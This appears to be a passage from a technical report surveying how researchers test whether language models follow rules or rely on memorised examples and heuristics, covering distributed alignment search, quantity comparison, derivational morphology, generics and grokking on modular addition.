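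where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes. If the equation holds for every change in an agreed set, the network implements the algorithm in this sense. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, such agreement does not by itself say where the network represents each variable. Researchers therefore usually also require a separate group of neurons for each one.

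In a language model, a variable may be spread over thousands of neurons. Distributed alignment search (Geiger and others, 2024) therefore looks for a subspace that represents the variable. It rotates the list of activity values into new coordinates, much as a map position can be given by distances north-east and north-west instead of north and east, and assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adding two-digit numbers keeps track of whether to carry a one. The base prompt is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source prompt is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Replacing the base prompt's values for the carry coordinates with those from the source prompt should change the answer from 91 to 81. An automatic procedure adjusts the rotation so that such swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible, and the researchers then measure how often the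 swaps work on new prompts.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to showing that a rule guides a model. However, researchers train the rotation to produce the effect, so the worry about probes applies here too.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) applied most of these methods to a task with a simple correct rule. They asked seven openly released models with 4 to 32 billion weights which of two lengths or masses was larger. In "110 cm or 1.2 m", the larger number belongs to the shorter length, so a model has to consider both numbers and units. The numbers had three decimal places and ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000. With four metric units of length, that allows over a thousand trillion different questions, far too many for a model to have memorised.

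The correct answer depends only on what Sasaki and colleagues call the quantity margin:

quantity margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, u₁ and u₂ are their units, and s(u) is the size of a unit in metres. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10,

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

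The second quantity is therefore about 9 per cent larger. A margin of 1 or −1 would mean one quantity was ten times the other.

The models were much worse at close comparisons. In one test, accuracy was about 100 per cent for margins between 1 and 2 in either direction, but only 75 to 79 per cent for margins within 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller. Very different mechanisms could produce this pattern. For example, a model that converted both lengths to metres but made small random errors would also fail mainly on close comparisons.

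To separate the possibilities, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogates to each model's preference, measured as the average log probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. They used 20,000 comparisons for fitting and 5,000 others for testing. One surrogate contained only the quantity margin, which represents the correct rule. Another contained the size of each quantity on a common scale, as if the model converted both before comparing them. Several used the difference between the numbers (log r₁ − log r₂) and the difference between the units (log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)). In the crudest of these, only the signs of the differences remained, that is, which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number sign favours 110 cm and the unit sign favours 1.2 m. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-weight model, on metric lengths:

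| Variables in the surrogate | R², all comparisons | R², margin within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin (the correct rule) | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Number and unit differences, exact values | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Number and unit differences, signs only | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Number and unit differences, in coarse steps | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| First digits, digit counts and unit differences, in coarse steps | 0.72 | 0.16 |

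When the quantities compared are close, the correct rule explains almost none of the variation in the model's preferences, while two crude signs explain three quarters of it. The preferences must therefore depend on how each quantity is divided into a number and a unit. Random errors in an exact conversion would not produce this dependence.

However, part of the gap arises because the surrogates are linear. The exact number and unit differences add up to the quantity margin and contain more information than their signs, yet they score only 0.06 on close comparisons. A linear surrogate based on the margin always predicts a weak preference when the margin is small. A model that compared lengths perfectly might strongly prefer the right answer however small the margin was, and a linear formula would describe it badly. Sasaki and colleagues repeated the analysis using small neural networks as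 surrogates, which can learn curved relationships. On close comparisons, the margin then scored 0.36 and the number and unit differences scored 0.74. The advantage was about half as large as before, but still substantial.

The signs also did less well when the questions mixed metric and imperial lengths. They scored 0.70 over all comparisons, against 0.78 for the correct rule, and on close comparisons both did slightly worse than guessing the average. The signs probably did less well because the sign of the unit difference is the same for a yard and a metre as for a millimetre and a mile. Coarse steps, which also reflect roughly how far apart the units are, scored 0.85 over all comparisons and 0.30 on close ones.

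A linear probe can predict a quantity from a model's activity even if the model never computes that quantity. In the same study, Sasaki and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the quantity margin from the activity in one of the middle layers, and it worked much better for the logarithmic margin than for a simple difference in metres. They used this to justify working with logarithms, but it isn't evidence that the model computes the margin. The margin is a sum of four terms, and if the activity encodes each term separately, the probe can add them up even if the model never does.

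The causal test used distributed alignment search at the last token of the second unit, where interventions had the strongest effect. It tested whether the model compares number with number and unit with unit before combining the results, or first works out the size of each quantity. These hypotheses can lead to opposite predictions, for example when the base question is "110 cm or 1.2 m" and the source questions are "5 m or 200 m" and "3 km or 7 m".

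If the model compares numbers and units separately, researchers should be able to give it the number difference from the first source question (log 5 − log 200 ≈ −1.6) and the unit difference from the second (log 1000 − log 1 = 3). The total is 1.4, which is positive, so the answer should change to 110 cm. If the model represents the size of each quantity, researchers should be able to give it the first quantity from one source question (5 m) and the second from the other (7 m). The second is larger, so the answer should still be 1.2 m.

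The researchers trained a separate rotation for each hypothesis. When they matched the examples across hypotheses and averaged the results over three layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, the output agreed with the prediction 89 per cent of the time for number and unit differences and 81 per cent for the sizes of the two quantities. A version that treated both numbers and both units as four separate variables reached 78 per cent. Random rotations gave about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, as did a test in which the researchers swapped the two source questions.

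These results support a narrower conclusion than the study's title suggests. The predicted answer after each intervention was the sign of the exact sum of the two differences, which is the correct rule applied to the new values, so both hypotheses describe ways of getting the right answer. The interventions favour separate comparisons of numbers and units over conversion to a common scale, but the evidence that the model combines those comparisons crudely comes from the surrogates.

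Sasaki and colleagues say that exact computation may coexist with heuristics in the same model, and that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism. The evidence for heuristics concerns models that answer immediately. They also looked at some answers from a related model trained to reason in writing. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, that model converted the first length to 45.97 mm and then compared the numbers.

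### Many mechanisms, one set of results

Causal tests compare only the hypotheses that researchers propose, and others might have passed too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list the possibilities. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that A or B is 1 but not both, or checking separately for A without B and for B without A. These methods always give the same result but use different intermediate steps.

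Méloux and colleagues first tried every way of removing parts of the network. They found 85 sub-networks that still gave perfect answers on their own, and on average they could interpret the neurons of each one as logic gates in 536 ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved exactly as each algorithm predicted under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

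These totals overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. They also dropped when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, and a language model has to learn far more. Large models may be less ambiguous for this reason, but nobody has demonstrated it. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 working sub-networks in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

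Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations as translations between a network and an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task passes the intervention test on every network that performs the task. In effect, a sufficiently complicated translation can carry out the algorithm itself. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to any output.

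This also happened in practice, on a task where models had to complete sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find something and Kristi gives it to someone, so that the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracked the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex translation, it matched language models perfectly even before training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. When the translation was limited to rotations, the match became nearly perfect only once a model had learned the task. The complex translations also failed on names that were not in their own training examples, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names.

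Restricting the translation to linear maps reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 2026 Sutter and colleagues returned to the imaginary neuron that registers gender and affects nothing. A direction of activity elsewhere in the same model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that copying in activity from a sentence about a woman changes "is" to "are". The experiment would then lead to the absurd conclusion that the model uses plural verbs after feminine subjects. The researchers found maps that did this in Pythia-1B, an ordinary, unmodified language model, and they call such combinations parasite features.

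Their maps were rotations followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the researchers proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations can produce the same illusion. The rotations in the quantity study are therefore less vulnerable to this illusion, but could still produce it.

That parasite is harmless because nobody would believe that gender controls verb number. The carry in two-digit addition is a more troubling case from the same paper. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, gets 99.1 per cent of such sums right. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace in the model where swapping the contents between prompts changed the answer as changing a carry would. But the model barely needed this subspace for addition. When they deleted it, the model still got 98.8 per cent of the sums right, about the same as when they deleted two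 dimensions at random.

Gareth Evans proposed deletion as a test for speakers of a hundred-sentence language, and here it revealed something that swapping had missed. Deletion isn't conclusive, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the model may encode the real carry nonlinearly. A second check is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two coincided for ordinary subject-verb agreement but were at right angles for the parasite features.

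Defenders of these methods have argued that this kind of objection is too demanding. In 2024 Makelov and others warned that swapping a subspace can activate pathways that are dormant when the model runs normally. Wu and others replied that such a subspace may still be a genuine representation, and that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic position seriously, noting that physicists use two standard formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement an algorithm, argue that which translations to allow should depend on generalisation and prediction. The failure on new names illustrates why, since a translation that works only for the names used to train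 it is of little use for predicting the model's behaviour.

The pragmatic reply is convincing as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so two algorithms that match on all four always give the same answer. Two explanations of a language model may fit every comparison tested so far but, like plus and quus, predict different answers to a new one, such as a comparison in light years. Researchers who want to know which explanation to rely on can find questions where the predictions differ and test the model on them.

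## Rules or similarity to remembered examples

In English, the adjective "selfish" becomes the noun "selfishness". Asked to form a noun from the invented adjective "friquish", a language model will probably produce "friquishness". It may have a rule that adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", or it may compare "friquish" with the "-ish" adjectives it remembers, which all take "-ness". Psychologists have long had tests that distinguish these two kinds of generalisation in people, and since 2022 researchers have adapted them for neural networks and language models.

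### Where the two accounts agree

A rule-based learner uses only the features that its rule mentions. An exemplar-based learner stores particular cases and compares each new case with all of them, usually on every feature. The standard mathematical version of the second idea is the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. In a simple form, the support for an answer A, given a new case x, is

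support for A = sum of nⱼ × exp(−d(x, j) ÷ s) over all stored cases j with answer A

Here d(x, j) is the distance between the new case and stored case j, and s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The weight nⱼ is 1 if each distinct case counts once, or the number of times the learner saw case j if every occurrence counts. The probability of A is its support divided by the total support for all answers.

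Suppose s and all the weights are 1, and a new adjective has two neighbours at distance 1 that take "-ness" and five at distance 3 that take "-ity". The support for "-ness" is 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 and the support for "-ity" is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The two close neighbours therefore outweigh the five distant ones, and the probability of "-ness" is about 75 per cent.

If all the similar remembered examples have the same answer, only that answer gets much support, and the exemplar model behaves like a rule. Success on very regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement or the "-ed" ending in the past-tense debate, is therefore weak evidence for either account.

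### The partial exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test on which the two accounts disagree and called it partial exposure. The learner sees coloured shapes with invented labels. Green things are "dax", purple things are "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The learner sees three of the four combinations and has to label the fourth:

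| | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | dax | ? |
| **Purple** | fep | fep |

Colour alone explains the labels, so a rule-based learner calls the green circle a "dax". An exemplar-based learner has no preference between the two labels, because the green circle is as similar to the green diamond, a "dax" of the same colour, as it is to the purple circle, a "fep" of the same shape.

A learner might also fail because it never learned that colour matters. To check this, the researchers train it again without the purple circle. Both kinds of learner should now answer "dax", because the green diamond is the only example that has anything in common with the green circle. The measure is

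exemplar tendency = accuracy without the purple circle − accuracy with it

The drop in accuracy is 0 for a learner that uses the colour rule and 0.5 (from 100 to 50 per cent) for a pure exemplar learner. A further condition, with only the green diamond and the purple circle, tests whether the learner picks up colour or shape more easily.

In a simple version with points on a plane, a linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored zero. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that generalises by similarity, scored high. Neural networks scored in between, with larger ones closer to the Gaussian process.

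"Rule-based" has a narrow meaning in this test. "Green diamonds are dax and everything else is fep" is also a rule, and it fits all three examples, but it makes the green circle a "fep". An exemplar learner could also pass for a rule-based one. Nosofsky's model allows some features to count for more than others when measuring the distance between examples, and a learner that gave shape no weight would call the green circle "dax" by comparing it with remembered examples. Dasgupta and colleagues measure how many features a learner relies on, which is related to, but different from, whether it uses rules or exemplars.

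Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave the test to transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They first trained small transformers on artificial items, each a list of 64 numbers, 32 per feature. A transformer that learned the labels during training, and so stored them in its weights, applied the one-feature rule to the missing combination. They trained another transformer to label items using labelled examples in its input. When the three combinations appeared only in that input, it split its answers evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar learner would. Random guessing would have spread the answers over three labels, because the input also contained a third.

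Models trained on ordinary text behaved differently. Chan and colleagues gave a language model with 70 billion weights prompts that paired colour and shape words with nonsense labels. In a control condition, colour and shape predicted the label equally well. The model followed the predictive feature more often than it followed that feature in the control, whether the feature was colour or shape, so it was partly rule-like in context. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-like, and one with 1 billion was hardly rule-like at all.

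Their explanation is that many patterns in language depend on only a few features, and that large models learn to look for such patterns in a prompt. In support of this, a small transformer became rule-like in context after training on sequences that required it. Enlarging the small transformers without changing the data had no such effect. The results are from 2022, and no published work seems to have repeated them on current models, which have also had much more post-training.

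More recent work shows that transformers can go beyond similarity. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a small task in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on whether the number of 1s in its neighbourhood is odd or even. Changing any one cell in the neighbourhood reverses the answer. With three cells, for example, 110 gives 0, but 010, 100 and 111, which each differ from it by one cell, all give 1. If training leaves out 110, a learner that relies on the nearest cases must get it wrong. A two-layer transformer nevertheless learned the missing entry, with up to 100 per cent accuracy, and the researchers extracted an exact version of the odd-or-even computation from its weights. This shows that the architecture can learn such a rule, but a language model trained on messy text may still rely on similarity where similarity works well.

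### Sensitivity or sensitiveness

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test on a real language model. It studies how models turn adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". The choice is almost fixed for some adjectives, such as those in "-able" and "-ish", and much less predictable for those in "-ive" and "-ous". The researchers chose GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights, because its training text, the Pile, is public. This let them fit a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model to words from the same text and check which one GPT-J resembled.

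The rule-based model was the Minimal Generalization Learner. It starts with pairs such as "selfish" and "selfishness", finds what several pairs share, and merges narrow rules into broader ones. Each rule's reliability score is the proportion of matching words that follow it, adjusted for how many matching words there are. For a new adjective, the program applies the most reliable rule that matches. The exemplar-based model was the Generalized Context Model. Each model had a type-based version, which counted every different word once, and a token-based version, which counted every occurrence. "Token" here has its linguistic meaning of an occurrence of a word, while elsewhere in this report it means a piece of text that a model processes.

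The researchers generated 50 nonce adjectives for each of the four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred anywhere in the Pile. For each adjective, they took the noun that GPT-J found more probable as its choice. They repeated this with twelve prompts. The last four columns below give the average share of adjectives for which each simple model made the same choice as GPT-J:

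| Ending | Different nouns in the Pile, "-ity" / "-ness" | Rules, by word | Rules, by occurrence | Exemplars, by word | Exemplars, by occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

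For adjectives with regular endings, the four simple models made the same choices, so they matched GPT-J equally well. For adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous", the four models agreed on only 54 per cent, and the exemplar model that counted occurrences matched GPT-J most closely.

The made-up adjective "pepulative" illustrates the difference. The most reliable matching rule adds "-ity" after "-tive", so both rule models predict "pepulativity". Most similar words also take "-ity", with 88 nouns from adjectives in "-lative" ending in "-ity" and only 27 in "-ness". But the closest neighbours include "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity". The exemplar model therefore predicts "-ity" if it counts each word once and "-ness" if it counts every occurrence. GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness".

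Hofmann and colleagues then tested GPT-J on 48,995 real adjectives, with ten different endings, to see whether it stores the examples that an exemplar account needs. For 89.5 per cent of the adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile. Even for adjectives in "-ive", where the ending is a poor guide, its preference matched the Pile 84 per cent of the time, so it must have stored a great deal about individual words.

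GPT-J might still have used a rule for the regular endings and memory for the rest, as in the dual-mechanism view. To test this, the researchers took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile and measured how much more probability GPT-J gave that noun than the missing one. They compared nouns that occur at most ten times with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. They reasoned that if a rule produces "selfishness" afresh each time, the word's frequency in training shouldn't matter. But GPT-J's preference was stronger for the frequent nouns with all ten endings and all twelve prompts, including the endings that almost always take "-ness". Frequency made the most difference for endings where "-ity" and "-ness" compete. The researchers concluded that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule, and that its regular behaviour is one end of a scale.

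### How strong the case against rules is

The evidence that GPT-J stores individual words is convincing. It is less certain that it uses no rules here, because the best exemplar model won by a small margin. For "-ive", the rule model that counts occurrences scored 0.662 and the exemplar model 0.688. This difference is little more than one word out of 50 adjectives and was not statistically significant. For "-ous", the difference was significant, but the better rule model was only about two words behind. Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about 30 per cent of these adjectives.

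How words are counted also mattered as much as the choice between rules and exemplars. The exemplar model that counts each word once was the worst of the four on both variable endings, though only slightly behind the weaker rule model on "-ous". The results therefore support only the exemplar model in which frequent words have much more influence, and do not favour similarity over rules in general.

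The frequency test has a different weakness, because it uses words that GPT-J had already seen. Hofmann and colleagues mention the possibility that language models memorise examples but generalise only by rule. Such a model would also be more confident about a frequent noun, because memory and rule would both favour it. In training, a model lowers its loss by giving frequent words higher probabilities, whether or not it could have built them by rule. The test does count against the strict theory that learners don't store regular forms at all. Showing that GPT-J has no rule for new words would require testing it on new words, and both accounts predict the same thing for new "-ish" adjectives.

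A rule with a probability attached could also explain why frequency matters most for the variable endings. Memory can add much more to a rule that works 65 per cent of the time than to one that works 99 per cent of the time. Hofmann and colleagues consider this pattern very hard to reconcile with rules, but that is true only if a rule is all-or-nothing and its outputs are never stored. One network can learn a rule and memorise individual cases at the same time, as the idealised networks in the first section did.

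A few of GPT-J's mistakes fit neither account. With one of the twelve prompts, it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although the Pile contains no nouns in "-ishity" and none of the simple models produced one. A preprint of the study, *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), attributes this to GPT-J giving some weight to the linguistically irrelevant letters before the suffix. The mistakes resemble "membled", where irrelevant details of a word also affected its ending. They were very rare, but a strict "-ish" rule would not produce them.

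The researchers also tested GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, by asking it to choose between nouns. They had no access to its training text, so they compared its choices with those of the simple models fitted to the Pile. According to the preprint, the best match on "-ive" was 0.50, no better than guessing. On "-ous", the exemplar model that counts occurrences reached 0.80 and the corresponding rule model 0.76. That difference amounts to two words, which is too few to show how GPT-4 generalises.

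GPT-4 also matched people's choices less often than GPT-J did. It chose the ending that most participants preferred for 44 per cent of the "-ive" adjectives and 40 per cent of the "-ous" ones, while GPT-J did so for 63 and 50 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, whereas very frequent words influence how language models generalise. But the majority preference for these endings is a poor standard for judging any model, because only eleven people judged each adjective and they agreed with one another barely more than chance (0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous", where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

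The study also compared responses to rare real words. People find a rare word such as "precancellation" more familiar if they recognise its parts. GPT-J gave rare words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. Hofmann and colleagues see this as further evidence that GPT-J lacks a human-like vocabulary of word parts. However, GPT-J's training rewarded it for estimating how often words occur, and a word can be rare and still feel familiar, so the probabilities and the familiarity judgements may measure different things.

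### Why nobody says "Mom laughed the baby"

Memory for individual words may also explain where a generalisation stops. English speakers say both "the water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water", but they say "the baby laughed" and not "Mom laughed the baby". Children sometimes make this kind of error and later stop, although adults rarely correct their grammar systematically. A rule that let every verb behave like "boil" would be too broad, so children must learn which verbs are exceptions.

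Linguists have two main theories of how children learn that sentences like "Mom laughed the baby" are wrong. According to statistical preemption, they gradually conclude this from repeatedly hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" where "Mom laughed the baby" would have meant the same thing. According to entrenchment, hearing any use of "laugh" has this effect, including "the baby laughed". In 2026, two studies tested these theories on language models and reached different conclusions.

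Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reported in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* that models show preemption. They tested fourteen models, all now old, from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA-2 and OLMo families. They measured how much more surprising an unusual sentence, such as "She donated the library the books", was to a model than the normal version, "She donated the books to the library". Surprise is the negative logarithm used in the training loss, but to base 2. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, the difference averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with one dominant competing form and 0.91 for equally frequent verbs without one. Entrenchment alone would give both groups similar values. In a set of 80 verbs, the difference had a correlation of 0.79 with human preferences.

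Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to this measure. Frequent exposure to "donated the books to the library" in training lowers that form's surprisal, which increases the difference even if the unusual form's surprisal stays the same. For example, if the normal sentence falls from 5 to 4 bits per word and the unusual one stays at 7, the difference grows from 2 to 3, but the model hasn't learned to avoid the unusual form. The verbs that Guo and colleagues classed as having a competing form are by definition those with one dominant construction, so part of the effect may come from how the verbs were classified.

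Wang and colleagues instead measured only how improbable the wrong sentence was, and varied the training text. They trained small models, with 115 million weights, on about 26 million words of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. They studied six verbs: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they removed sentences like "she made me laugh" from one version of the text, and the same number of other uses of the verb from another. If preemption is right, models trained on the first version should assign a higher probability to "Tommy laughed Mary" than models trained on the second, because the first version lacks the main evidence against it.

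Models trained without "made me laugh" gave "laughed me" a lower probability, so training on the first phrase had apparently made the second slightly more acceptable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from verbs like "boil", which occur in both constructions, that a verb found in one is likely to occur in the other. When the researchers removed the "made me" construction for all verbs at once, forms like "laughed me" became slightly more probable, as preemption predicts.

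In the adjective study, GPT-J's choice of noun depended heavily on its memory of particular words, whereas these models seem to have learned a connection between two constructions and extended it to verbs it doesn't apply to. The experiment has little statistical power for the rarer verbs, since "smile" occurs in the "made me" construction only fifteen times in the whole text. Neither study shows what a current model, trained on trillions of tokens, does with verbs like "laugh".

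### Striped tigers and cars with radios

"Tigers are striped" and "cars have radios" are both true in general, but people understand them differently. Having stripes is part of being a tiger, and an albino tiger doesn't make the statement false, while having a radio is merely common among cars. Psychologists call the first property principled and the second statistical. Some have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations alone, because the sentences have the same form. A model that tracked only how common properties are should treat principled and statistical properties alike when they are equally common.

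Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, tested this with 208 statements. On a scale from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), people rated "airplanes have wings" 2.9 and "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" 2.6. Adding "because they are airplanes" to a statement about airplanes having passengers lowered its rating more, from 1.8 to 0.6. People still distinguished the two kinds of property after the researchers controlled for how common each property was.

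For six older models (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT and GPT-2), the study measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of the thing and the property. The similarity was higher for principled properties, but almost all of this difference disappeared after controlling for how common the properties were, leaving only a marginal effect in ALBERT. The study asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly. GPT-3.5 showed a barely significant difference (t = 2.05) and GPT-4 a clear one (t = 5.18). Because the method changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the older models may have looked worse than they were. This doesn't affect the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, since both were tested the same way.

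Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested newer models on a harder contrast. "Ducks lay eggs" expresses a principled property even though male ducks don't lay any. They compared twelve statements of this kind with twelve like "cars have radios", which describe properties that people judge slightly more common. Each model rated how characteristic the properties were, from −3 to +3. The table gives the average rating of the first group minus that of the second, after allowing for how common the model itself judged the properties to be:

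| Model | Difference in rating | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | yes |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | yes |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.23 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.24 | no |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.16 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.17 | no |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.12 | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.41 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.49 | yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.24 | no |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.41 | yes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.10 | yes |

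The two newest models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, made the distinction most strongly. They were also the only two that reasoned before answering, so the improvement may come from reasoning as much as from better training. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Llama-3.1-70B did worse than some models a tenth as large.

The question in this test explained the distinction to the models, so a high score shows that they can apply it when asked. Abassy and colleagues also examined whether it affects a more ordinary judgement, namely how acceptable a statement is. They started from a formula that other researchers had fitted to human ratings in 2022:

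acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

P is how common the property is in the kind, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than similar ones, from −3 to +3. A rare but distinctive property, with P = 10 and C = 2, scores 0.71, so people should tend to accept the statement. This helps explain why "mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true although few mosquitoes do.

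The formula gives 1.79 for a very common property with no distinctive value, say P = 90 and C = 0. It therefore predicts that people will readily accept "Canadians are right-handed", but they reject it, and so do most of the larger models. Nearly all the models also rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians. Across statements that ascribe a property to a kind, P and C explained only 3 to 24 per cent of the variation in acceptability for most of the larger and reasoning models. Adding ratings of how characteristic and how striking the property was raised this to between 33 and 50 per cent, and nearly all of the gain came from the ratings of how characteristic it was.

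In six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the researchers also found a direction of internal activity associated with a property being characteristic. Pushing the activity in that direction raised the acceptability rating in every model, more than an equal push in a random direction did. These models' judgements therefore depend on more than how common a property is. However, the models' ratings of whether a statement was factually accurate predicted acceptability better than any other factor, and accounted for most of the influence of characteristic properties. A model could have learned from text that people say "ducks lay eggs" and seldom say "Canadians are right-handed", without having a general principle that separates the two.

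## Algorithms and collections of shortcuts inside the network

Addition has no exceptions, so it is an easier place to look for exact rules than English nouns in "-ity" and "-ness", where any learner must memorise some exceptions. A network that adds correctly may have memorised the sums, learned one procedure that covers them all, or combined many heuristics that each help with only some of them. Since 2023, researchers have examined the internal workings of several networks to find out which of these they do.

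### Addition on a clock

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. After 112 the count starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After training, it was almost always right on the pairs it had never seen, and the researchers worked out from its weights how it got the answers.

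The network converts each number into positions on circles. On a circle with frequency w = 2πk ÷ 113, where k is a whole number, the number a sits at the angle w × a. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and an angle that passes a full turn ends up in the right place without any extra step. The network obtains the combined angle from an identity taught in school trigonometry, together with a matching one for the sine:

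cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

The trained network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It gives each possible answer c a score:

score of c = sum over the five circles of α × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here α is a weight that can differ between circles. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1. If every α is 1, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 5. A single circle would not be enough, because on the circle with k = 14 the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. But over all five circles, 45 scores only 1.4, and another wrong answer, 38, scores about −2.

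This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues used it in place of the scores, the loss on new pairs fell, so most of what the formula left out was noise. The network got worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and better when they removed everything else. Deleting the ten directions of activity that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability. The formula therefore describes a compact guiding rule.

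The network began by memorising the training pairs rather than using this method. It had memorised them within about 1,400 passes through the training set, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did on its training pairs when they removed the five frequencies. This score got steadily worse from pass 1,400 onwards, so the network was already relying less on memory and more on the circles. Its accuracy on new pairs had barely moved by then, and jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering. The main cause seems to be weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, because the circles can produce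 the answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked, and with enough training pairs they generalised without a delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise divides the network into a memorising part and a generalising part, and proposes that only these two matter for the loss.

A network can look like a jumble of parts when researchers describe its inputs in the wrong terms. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 used all the frequencies at once, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the method of analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. If one arranges the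 numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's activity is concentrated in a few frequencies.

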